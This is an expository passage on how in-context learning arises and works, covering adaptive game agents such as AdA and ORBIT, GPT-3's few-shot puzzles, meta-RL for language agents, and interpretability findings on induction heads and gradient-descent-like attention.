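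The agents' experimenting in XLand may be the least planned of the behaviours in these four projects, and it is also the hardest to confirm as learning. Nobody programmed it or trained for it directly, and the researchers describe it only as a potential consequence of their training method.

### Agents trained to adapt

Two years later, another DeepMind team made adaptation the goal. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) changed XLand so that an agent would have to experiment. Objects can now react with each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both vanish when they come close, leaving a purple cube. The rules differ from task to task, and the program can hide some or all of them from the agent. Some reactions use up objects that the agent needs, so a wrong combination can make the task impossible to finish.

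The agent, AdA, plays the same task several times in a row. Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial, and unlike its predecessor, it receives its last reward as an input. This is the RL² arrangement on a much larger scale. During training, the agent had one to six trials per task. For the main experiments, it drew on 25 billion tasks and trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than a century of continuous play.

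To measure adaptation directly, Bauer and colleagues froze AdA's weights, gave it between 1 and 13 trials on a new task, and recorded its score in the last trial. To make the scores comparable, they divided each by the score of an agent trained further on the test tasks. On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, AdA scored higher in the last trial when it had more trials. The largest gain came from the second trial. On the first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at tasks it could do straight away.

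One task that the researchers wrote by hand shows the pattern. The agent had to combine the right pair of objects, and combining the wrong pair made them disappear. With one or two trials, it tried combinations and either found the solution or reached a dead end. With more trials, it went straight to the right objects and took shorter routes. By the eighth trial, it came close to the score of the agent with further training. The XLand case studies lacked this evidence because nobody checked whether a success improved the next attempt.

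The researchers also had people play 30 of the hand-written tasks. Median scores rose over successive trials for both the people and AdA, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did, especially in the early trials. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also measured each group against its own best result. This corrects for a handicap that lowers all of a group's scores, but it compares only how quickly the groups improved, not how well they played.

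People could solve some tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely happened in AdA's training. AdA solved others that people couldn't, probably because they demanded very precise control. The comparison shows that AdA could adapt to a new XLand task within minutes, as people do. But all of AdA's training took place in worlds of this kind, so the comparison gives no reason to expect the same speed elsewhere.

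### What AdA's adaptation depended on

Bauer and colleagues trained many variants of AdA to see which ingredients mattered. They trained each variant from a single random starting point because they had found little difference between starting points. In the photograph game, by contrast, most training runs fell short.

The type of memory made a large difference. A plain recurrent network of the same size did not adapt in these tasks. When the researchers let it look back at selected earlier states, it achieved most of the transformer's performance, though the transformer remained the best. Longer memory also helped, even when a shorter memory could already hold the whole series of trials. The researchers think a transformer can more easily use stored activations directly than rely on traces of them in later activations.

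But memory was useful only if training had rewarded the agent for using it. Agents trained on at most six trials per task stopped improving after about thirteen trials, even with a longer memory. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 trials, the agents did much better in later trials, and better still with a longer memory. With both changes, they could continue to adapt for more than half an hour. Hochreiter's networks and the agents in Lange and Sprekeler's grid had also learned in ways that suited the length of their training episodes.

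Larger networks did better too. The researchers compared transformers with 6 million to 265 million weights and found that size helped most when the agent had several trials, so it improved adaptation more than first attempts. But the largest network was not always the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. When trained from scratch, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth its size. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent the early part of training partly imitating an agent that had already learned.

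To test the effect of task diversity, Bauer and colleagues compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on one of 25 billion. The larger pool led to better results on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network, which suggests that big networks are especially likely to fit a limited set of tasks too closely. These totals are not directly comparable with the 8,192 tasks that were enough for Kirsch's network, because the 25 billion tasks are all the pairings of 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, so each task shares its world or its game with many others.

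Agents also did far worse when they trained on tasks picked evenly at random from the pool than when the training program favoured tasks at the edge of their ability. Making the network larger helped less with a pool of simple tasks than with a pool of the same size but more complex tasks. A developer therefore can't judge from the number of tasks alone whether training will produce an agent that adapts.

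The researchers trained another version of AdA on tasks in which two players share a goal. On new tasks like these, two copies of the agent playing together scored much higher than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the copies divided the work, and in some recordings one copy passed objects over a wall to the other. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this, since a random partner may get in the way and a capable one can help without dividing the work. But the copies did improve with more trials, and the researchers had rewarded them only for reaching the shared goal.

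AdA's ability to adapt was almost entirely planned. The researchers wanted it, knew from earlier work how to train for it, and left training to determine only how AdA would adapt. Its response to demonstrations was closer to unplanned. In one experiment, an expert agent controlled AdA's character for the first trial while AdA only received observations. Nothing like this had happened in training, but AdA scored higher in the remaining trials than it did without a demonstration. It still could not match the demonstration. The researchers compare this to giving a language model an example of what it should do. Demonstrations by people worked remarkably well on some tasks but did not help AdA exceed the limits set by its training tasks.

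## Evidence from language models, in text and in games

AdA's designers built its training so that adapting would earn reward. A language model starts with a simpler job, predicting the next token in a large body of text, but it can still pick up a new rule from its input. The following prompt breaks off in the middle of a puzzle:

> engard = garden
>
> owwind = window
>
> etplan = planet
>
> lyinevitab =

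A reader can infer from the first three lines that the first two letters belong at the end, so the answer is "inevitably". The prompt doesn't state the rule, and strings such as "owwind" rarely occur in ordinary text. A language model that completes the last line correctly has either worked out the rule from the examples or solved the line as an anagram, in both cases without any change to its weights.

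### What GPT-3 could pick up from a prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used puzzles of this kind to test GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. They made the puzzles by distorting 10,000 common words in five ways. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task with no solved examples, one, or as many as its context could hold, usually 10 to 100. The table shows how many puzzles GPT-3 solved.

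| Puzzle | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Anagram, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
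| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Since GPT-3 could rarely solve these puzzles from a description alone, Brown and colleagues think it learned to solve them during the test, though they can't rule out that similar puzzles occurred in the training text. The bottom row shows that a hundred examples did not help GPT-3 with reversal, even though it is the simplest of the five rules for a person. GPT-3 receives text in tokens that average about 0.7 words, so it has no direct access to individual letters. It can apparently learn a rule from examples only if its weights already allow it to apply the rule.

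Examples also helped GPT-3 with arithmetic. On four-digit addition, it scored 4% with only a description of the task, 14% with one example and 25.5% with many. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their tests and found only 17. GPT-3 could also use invented words after a single definition. Told that a Gigamuru is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." On some tasks, though, examples barely helped. Even with examples, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

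Brown and colleagues were looking for in-context learning in GPT-3, although it is often cited as an ability that nobody intended. Earlier work with GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model, had tried to specify tasks through the input, with poor results, such as 4% on a set of factual questions. Bigger models had been getting steadily better at predicting text, and Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with size too. They describe GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. Like others, they published this explanation after seeing the results, but the expense of training a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 suggests that they didn't find the effect by accident.

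The training objective scores the prediction of every token equally and has no term for learning from examples, and the researchers did not arrange the text into tasks as Hochreiter and colleagues had done. By 2020, then, they wanted the ability to learn from examples and roughly expected it, though nobody had programmed it in. If it first appeared without anyone intending it, that must have been in GPT-2 or an earlier model.

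Brown and colleagues called the process "meta-learning" but left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or recognised old ones. They suggested the answer varies by task. Nobody could learn to translate French from a few dozen sentence pairs, so the examples in a translation prompt can only show GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use. It is more likely to have learned to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt.

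GPT-3 could even get better at learning within a single prompt. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-3 had to learn a numerical relationship from examples in each of a series of tasks. On a single task, it did about as well as a standard statistical method. Its predictions were more accurate on the last task than on the first, apparently because it had adjusted its initial expectations to the kind of task. This meets Thrun and Pratt's definition of learning to learn, and both levels of learning took place within the prompt.

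### Working out what kind of text it is

Predicting text well requires a model to infer things that the text doesn't state. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of short biographies, which tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that recognises a text as a short biography can better predict its next word. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring what Xie and colleagues call the document's concept, although nobody labels the documents.

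Now suppose the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", followed on new lines by "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Each line is evidence for the same concept, so "Polish" becomes the likeliest next word. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the concept,

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

This has the same structure as Ortega and colleagues' formula, with concepts instead of tasks. The model averages the predictions that suit each concept, weighting them by the concept's probability given the prompt.

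The argument has a gap, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Prompts are unnatural documents, and the jumps between examples could point the model to the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the model's predictions still become as accurate as possible with enough examples, provided that for every wrong concept $\theta$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

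Here $\theta^*$ is the right concept and $k$ is the number of tokens in an example. Each term on the left measures how strongly one token, on average, favours the right concept over the wrong one. The right side is an upper limit on the misleading evidence from a jump. Suppose each example favours the right concept by 3 to 1, while the jump before it favours the wrong one by at most 2 to 1. Combined, they still favour the right concept by at least 1.5 to 1, and ten examples with their jumps together favour it by at least about 58 to 1. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

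To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, each a different set of probabilities for what follows what. They trained transformers and LSTMs to predict this text. The networks' accuracy on prompts rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. Examples did not help when all the documents came from one concept, because there was nothing to infer, or when the training text contained every possible transition at random.

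The same failure occurred when the prompts came from five new concepts. This looks like pure task identification, in which the network uses the examples to pick out one of the concepts it learned in training. But five is a very small number, and the networks of Raventós and colleagues learned new tasks only after training on thousands, so this failure is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the web. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a model might go beyond its training text by combining familiar content with a familiar operation, such as copying or reordering, in a pairing absent from that text. GPT-3 may have solved the rotated words this way.

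Later theorists have loosened some of the assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a result for text from a mixture of $N$ sources, in which the error from in-context learning is at most $\log(N)/\tau$ for a context of length $\tau$. Squaring the number of sources only doubles this limit, and doubling the context cancels the increase. If the result carries over to real text, a moderately long prompt could be enough even when the documents a model handles vary enormously.

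### Clusters and rare items

A network can also predict text by storing information in its weights instead of inferring from the context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of language that favour inference from context. One is that words come in clusters, so a surname that is rare in general will probably turn up again once it has appeared in an article. Another is that a few words are very common, while a great many are rare. A network gets little practice with any particular rare word, but the earlier part of the document often contains what the network needs to predict it.

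Chan and colleagues tested this with the labelled handwritten characters that Singh and colleagues later used to study how in-context learning fades. They varied the share of training inputs that contained a cluster, meaning that the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't simply pick the most frequent label. In the other inputs, all the characters were drawn at random. They then tested the networks on new characters with random labels.

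The networks learned better from the context and stored less in their weights when more of the training inputs were clustered. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did raising it further to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. In-context learning needed both clusters and many characters. It also improved when the handwriting varied more, which surprised the researchers because varied handwriting makes the task harder. The variation turned out to hinder memorising more than it hindered learning from the context.

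When all characters were equally common, no network was good at both memorising and learning from the context. But when the second most common character appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the network memorised the common characters and could also learn new ones from its context. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern.

Recurrent networks with the same number of weights did not learn from the context, which Chan and colleagues take as evidence that the transformer design matters too. But in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, LSTMs beat transformers. On one version of the artificial text, an LSTM reached 96% accuracy and the best transformer 85%. Xie and colleagues suspect that an LSTM happens to suit the way they generated their documents. The task Chan and colleagues used may also have favored transformers, because comparing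 a new image with eight earlier ones requires a lot of working memory, which also gave transformers the advantage in the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues. A transformer therefore seems to be an advantage for some kinds of in-context learning but not a requirement for all.

The two accounts are compatible, because Xie and colleagues describe what a network infers from its context, while Chan and colleagues describe when training favours this inference over memorising. Both groups worked with small networks and artificial data, so their results are good evidence about what can produce in-context learning but weaker evidence about what produced it in GPT-3.

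### A language model on a frozen lake

In all these tests, somebody else supplied the examples. An agent in a game has to produce its own by trying actions. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* that language-model agents do not explore reliably without a lot of help.

Before their study of the conditions for exploration, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tried to turn a language model into a reinforcement learner in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*. They added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion, and trained the added weights to estimate the value of each move in Frozen Lake. The model's context contained a record of earlier moves, positions and rewards, but not the map. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The training data came from a conventional learning program that had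 played 250 maps. Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the episodes from each map so that the model could not just imitate a player who gets better over time. The map changed every 20 to 40 episodes.

They then tested the model on 50 new maps, three to five tiles wide and high. At first it reached the goal in about 10% of episodes, and the researchers report that it improved by about 900% with experience. This figure is hard to interpret because many of the model's early moves were random. The model explored poorly by itself, so the researchers replaced some of its moves with random ones and phased these out over the first 20 episodes. The initial 10% therefore largely reflects random play, and part of the rise would have appeared even if the model had learned nothing during the test.

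In a more convincing experiment, the researchers changed the map after 30 episodes without telling the model. Its score dropped and then recovered almost to its previous level. If the random moves did not start again with the new map, the model was choosing all its own moves by then, so the recovery probably came from an inner learning process. In a smaller test, the researchers put two recorded walks into the context, one leading to a hole and the other to the goal. The paths crossed, and the model had to follow part of one and then switch to the other. It did this in all five trials.

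The title is broader than these results support, since every test used Frozen Lake. The model still improved on maps six or seven tiles wide, but by less. Most of its failures happened because it walked in circles, avoiding the holes but never exploring the whole map. Rentschler and Roberts suggested, among other remedies, that training should also count rewards from future episodes. They did this in their later paper, and other groups have built training methods around it.

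### Training that pays for a useful failure

Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. It had up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, which stayed in its context for the next attempt. The value of an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ was

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

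Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts and $\gamma$ was usually 0.6. If success is worth 1 and rewards are not discounted within an attempt, the actions in a failed first attempt receive a value of 0.6 when the second attempt succeeds, or 0.36 when only the third does. Ordinary reward training would give them 0, even if they revealed useful information.

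The table compares this method with the best of the ordinary reward-training methods the researchers tried, which used the same number of practice attempts per update. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes to marked places. In Minesweeper, the player finds hidden mines, and Webshop simulates an online shop.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Meta-RL, first attempt | Meta-RL, within three |
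|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In two of the three tasks, the meta-RL agent did worse than the ordinary one on its first attempt and overtook it later. An agent that uses its first attempt to gather information would show this pattern.

But the rise over three attempts does not prove that the agent learned from its failures, because extra attempts help even a player who remembers nothing. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard and attempts were independent, a player with a 44.1% chance of success per attempt would have a 1 − 0.559³, or about 83%, chance of succeeding within three, which is higher than the agent's 74.4%. Boards differ in difficulty, so the real figure for a player without memory would be lower, but some of the agent's gain could still come from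 trying something different each time. Jiang and colleagues found that their agent's attempts varied more than the ordinary agent's.

The best evidence for learning comes from changing what the agent carries over between attempts. The version with only the record of earlier attempts in its context solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, while the version with only its own reflections solved 56.4%. If later attempts succeeded only because they differed from earlier ones, the content of the memory would not obviously matter. However, the researchers trained each version separately, so the difference may partly reflect what the agents learned in training.

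A gain in Sokoban is odd because the player can see the whole board, so a perfect planner would learn nothing from a failed attempt. But a language model that plans badly can still learn from a failed attempt that its plan doesn't work.

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of task and tested them on two others. The meta-RL agent succeeded in 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 58% and 36% for the ordinary agent. The test tasks share their world and most of their actions with the training tasks, so the agent did not have to go far beyond its training.

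### Five games for practice and two for the test

Lin, Zhu and colleagues at Boston University and LinkedIn (2026) tried for broader transfer with a method called ORBIT, described in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained language models from the Qwen3 family on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The models played three episodes of each task in a row, and the reward was the number of episodes they won. The researchers then tested the models on two other games. In one, the model had to find its way through a maze while seeing only its immediate surroundings. The other was Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

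The main comparison used a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often it succeeded in the third episode.

| Game | No game training | Ordinary reward training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The ordinary version trained on the same five games but earned its reward in single episodes. Unlike ORBIT, it did not keep improving from one episode to the next. This matters in Mastermind, where an episode allows only three guesses but the task stays the same in all three episodes, so a player who uses the earlier feedback effectively has nine guesses.

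Lin and colleagues say that the test games differ substantially from the training games. This claim is more convincing for the maze than for Mastermind, which closely resembles Wordle because in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and is told which parts are right. ORBIT's advantage over ordinary training was 38 percentage points in Mastermind and 10 in the maze, which is less like the training games. Two games are also a small sample compared with a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, which consists of many unfamiliar games with unexplained rules.

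The researchers also counted how many new places the model visited in the maze after a failure. In the second episode, the untrained model visited 1.6 on average, the ordinarily trained version 4.1 and ORBIT 4.7, so most of the increase in exploration came with ordinary training. ORBIT led the ordinarily trained version by more in success than in exploration, which suggests that it made better use of what it found. However, a small increase in exploration could sometimes be enough to reach the goal.

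In one recorded maze, the ORBIT model failed twice, then summed up both failures in its reasoning and took a new route to the goal. Lin and colleagues had instructed it to use information from earlier episodes, so the behaviour was less spontaneous than they suggest when they stress that nobody had told it to reflect.

Larger models gained more from the training, especially in the third episode. Lin and colleagues report that their version with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these games. To compare model sizes, they chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test games, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

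ORBIT and the method of Jiang and colleagues were both designed to produce models that adapt, and both reward adaptation. Two projects in 2025 examined a separate question, whether practice at games also improves reasoning elsewhere. SPIRAL trained a language model through games against itself, including a simplified form of poker. ViGaL used simple arcade-style games such as Snake to train a language model that also handles images. Both projects reported better results on mathematics tests, although the games contained no mathematics problems.

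Such gains need controls. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short reward training on mathematics mainly changes how a model formats its answers. A model that learns in a game to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer could therefore score higher on a mathematics test without reasoning any better. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare it with a model rewarded only for format. Even a real gain would not show an inner learning process, because the outer process would have stored a useful skill in the weights, as in OpenAI's attempt to transfer skills from hide-and-seek.

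### New abilities or more reliable ones

The same question arises for reward training in general, because a language model can do many things before this training that it does only rarely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues studied training in which a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics. The base model is the model before reward training. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Yue and colleagues concluded that such training helps a model find correct answers in fewer tries but adds no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning.

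The argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each independent try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually seem unable to solve it, but given 64 tries, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. This chance is called its pass@64. If reward training raises the model's success rate on a single try from 5% to 80%, its pass@64 rises only from 96% to nearly 100%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes findings that pass@k for large $k$ stays the same or falls after reward training.

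The way such training works gives some reason to expect this. A common method, which Lin and colleagues also used, samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct, it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and becomes more likely, while the others score −0.25 and become less likely. If all four are wrong, all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Davis and Recht (2025), cited in the survey on reward modelling, state formally that no method of this type can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

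The formal point is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so nearly every solution is in principle within the base model's range. If a model would find a solution once in a million tries, the solution almost certainly won't appear in 64, and training that makes it likely has in practice created an ability. The model also uses the same weights for every problem, so success on easy problems can change how it approaches hard ones. Once it begins to solve some of the hard ones, it can learn from them directly. This is presumably why the order of the problems might matter, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that a suitable order can take a model further than its base.

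*Beyond the Black Box* also describes a reply based on longer training. With enough time and periodic resets, reward training led models to strategies that, according to the survey, were absent from the base model. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched the base model, since a limited number of samples can easily miss a rare strategy. The test problems may also have been in the base model's training text (contamination), in which case an apparent gain in reasoning may only be better recall.

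*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reward training, when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right afterwards. When the researchers sampled answers from the base model, it was right in 23.5% of single tries and solved all 29 problems within 64 tries, so these abilities were not especially rare before training. But the experiment covers only one small model and fairly easy problems, for which the model had little need of new abilities. The researchers also found that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to its larger effect on format.

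*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two sides in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few different decisions could matter a great deal in a long solution, where one mistake can invalidate every later step.

The evidence from games also suggests that reward training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. DeepMind's AdA started from random weights and trained for 100 billion steps before it adapted well, whereas Lin and colleagues updated their model's weights only 100 times. So few updates could hardly build a learning procedure from nothing, but they could teach a model to use an existing one consistently. Jiang and colleagues found that their base model produced the most varied attempts, though few succeeded. Ordinary reward training sharply reduced this variety, while their own method preserved more of it.

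If this is right, the inner learning process in these game-playing agents comes largely from text prediction, and the training for adaptation made it reliable. Researchers could test this by running the base model through the same three episodes many times and counting how often it improves from one episode to the next the way the trained model does.

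## Identifying the learned procedure inside the network

Counting how often a model improves can show that it adapts, but not how it does so. Researchers have to examine the network's activations and weights to find out whether it keeps a tally of results, recognises a familiar task or searches through plans.

One tool is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. OpenAI used one to predict the size of the cube from the memory of the network controlling the robot hand. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers often restrict it to a weighted sum of the activations (a linear probe).

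In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the network is running to see how its behaviour changes. In an ablation, for example, they set one component's output to zero. If the behaviour changes, the component contributed to it. Removing parts of a network can do general damage, though, so a good experiment also removes comparable parts that shouldn't matter. Ablation can also miss a component that contributes, because if two components do the same job, removing one may change very little.

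Researchers can also analyse the weights to work out what the network must compute. This gives the strongest evidence, since it covers inputs that nobody has tested. So far, it has worked mainly in small or simplified networks.

### Copying what came next

A transformer relates the tokens in its context through components called attention heads. At each position, a head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position.

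*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. In the text "Vera Molnar smiled. Vera", with each word treated as one token, the first head, in an early layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Molnar" then also records that "Vera" came before it. In a later layer, the second head, called the induction head, matches the final "Vera" against these records. It gives most of its weight to the position of "Molnar", which makes "Molnar" more likely as the next word.

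The rule works for any two tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is a procedure rather than a stored list. It is also crude. In a passage from *Harry Potter* where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice, models that had acquired induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers to find out how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. They measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which covers much more than learning a task from examples. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed at the same early stage of training at which this measure rose sharply. Neither happened in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads because these heads need the output of a head in an earlier layer.

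The researchers then changed the design so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had also worked out the mechanism from the weights of one such model.

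The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest ones, and they point out that a more general ability to combine layers could have appeared at the same time and caused both changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in mid-sized pretrained language models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences when all their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

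Literal copying can't explain how GPT-3 solved "lyinevitab", because "inevitably" doesn't occur in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suspect that some induction heads in large models match tokens by meaning. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found one that helped to translate between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type, often skipping lines of another type that shared a word. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the definition of an induction head. These selected examples don't show how much of a large model's learning works this way.

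In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces the basic mechanism, the induction head, in a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training could change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

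### Gradient descent in a single pass

Copying helps little when the network has to calculate the answer. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, each number is twice the one before. An attention head that matches 8 with the most similar earlier number finds 4 and predicts 8, the number that followed it. A learner that fits a rule to the earlier pairs predicts 16.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do such fitting. Suppose the context contains two examples, $x = 1$ with the answer 2 and $x = 2$ with the answer 4, and the network must give the answer for $x = 3$. A simple model predicts $w \cdot x$ and starts with $w = 0$. Gradient descent changes $w$ to reduce the average squared error on the examples. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2, the first step raises $w$ to 1, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 3, halfway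 to the right answer. The same prediction can be calculated without ever writing down $w$:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples. The formula gives 0.1 · (2 · 3 + 4 · 6) = 3.

A linear attention layer, the simplified kind used in Jiuqi Wang's proof about temporal-difference learning, can compute this sum directly. It compares the new input with each example's input and adds up the answers, weighting each by how closely the inputs match. It can also replace each answer with the part still unexplained, here 1 and 2. A second layer can then take another step, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

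To find out whether training would produce such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten examples each. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Its weights also matched the ones the researchers had constructed by hand, after accounting for equivalent scalings. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no single layer of this kind can do better than one step of gradient descent on linear problems.

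But the researchers had trained the layer specifically to learn from examples. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next point in artificial sequences, where a hidden rule turned each point into the next.

After training, the first layer combined each point with the one before it. A probe could read the previous point almost perfectly from the current position. The first half of the induction mechanism performs the same operation, but here it gives the later layers pairs of inputs and answers to learn from. In simplified networks with six linear attention layers, the trained weights were so structured that 16 numbers per head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss. The procedure also reduced the error faster than plain gradient descent, because the layers rescaled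 the inputs as they went.

For standard transformers, the researchers used probes and measured performance instead of reading the weights. Probes predicted the next point more accurately from deeper layers and longer contexts. The errors of transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they would after three and seven steps of the proposed procedure. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the procedure to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers. But any other method that came equally close to the best possible fit would produce similar errors.

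A mistake the networks made is better evidence. The researchers gave them ordinary lists of examples, in which inputs and answers alternate. A network that pairs every token with the next will also pair each answer with the unrelated input that follows it. As expected, the networks' error rose briefly at the start before it fell. A standard fitting method given the same false pairs showed the same pattern. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise in error.

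It is much less clear whether language models learn from prompts in this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the earlier experiments trained networks explicitly for in-context learning, and that the hand-constructed weights have properties that real language models lack. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and found that the two changed its predictions differently. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their result is evidence against a simple equivalence, but gradient descent on some small model encoded in the activations would be harder to rule out.

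The question was still open in 2026, when *Context Collapse* described gradient descent and inferring a hidden task as two current explanations of in-context learning. The two may be compatible, since fitting a rule to examples is one way of inferring which task produced them.

### Prediction errors in a language model

Learning from reward requires a further mechanism, because the examples don't contain the right answers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. These errors are the differences between a prediction of future reward and a better one made a step later.

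In the main task, Llama chose left or right to reach a state called Apple or Orange, then chose left or right again and received a reward. The first choice earned no reward itself, so the model could learn its value only from what followed. Llama played 30 episodes, with random moves in the first seven, and often found the best route. A smaller version, with 8 billion weights, did no better than chance. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, fitted the larger model's choices better than a rule that counted only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated earlier choices.

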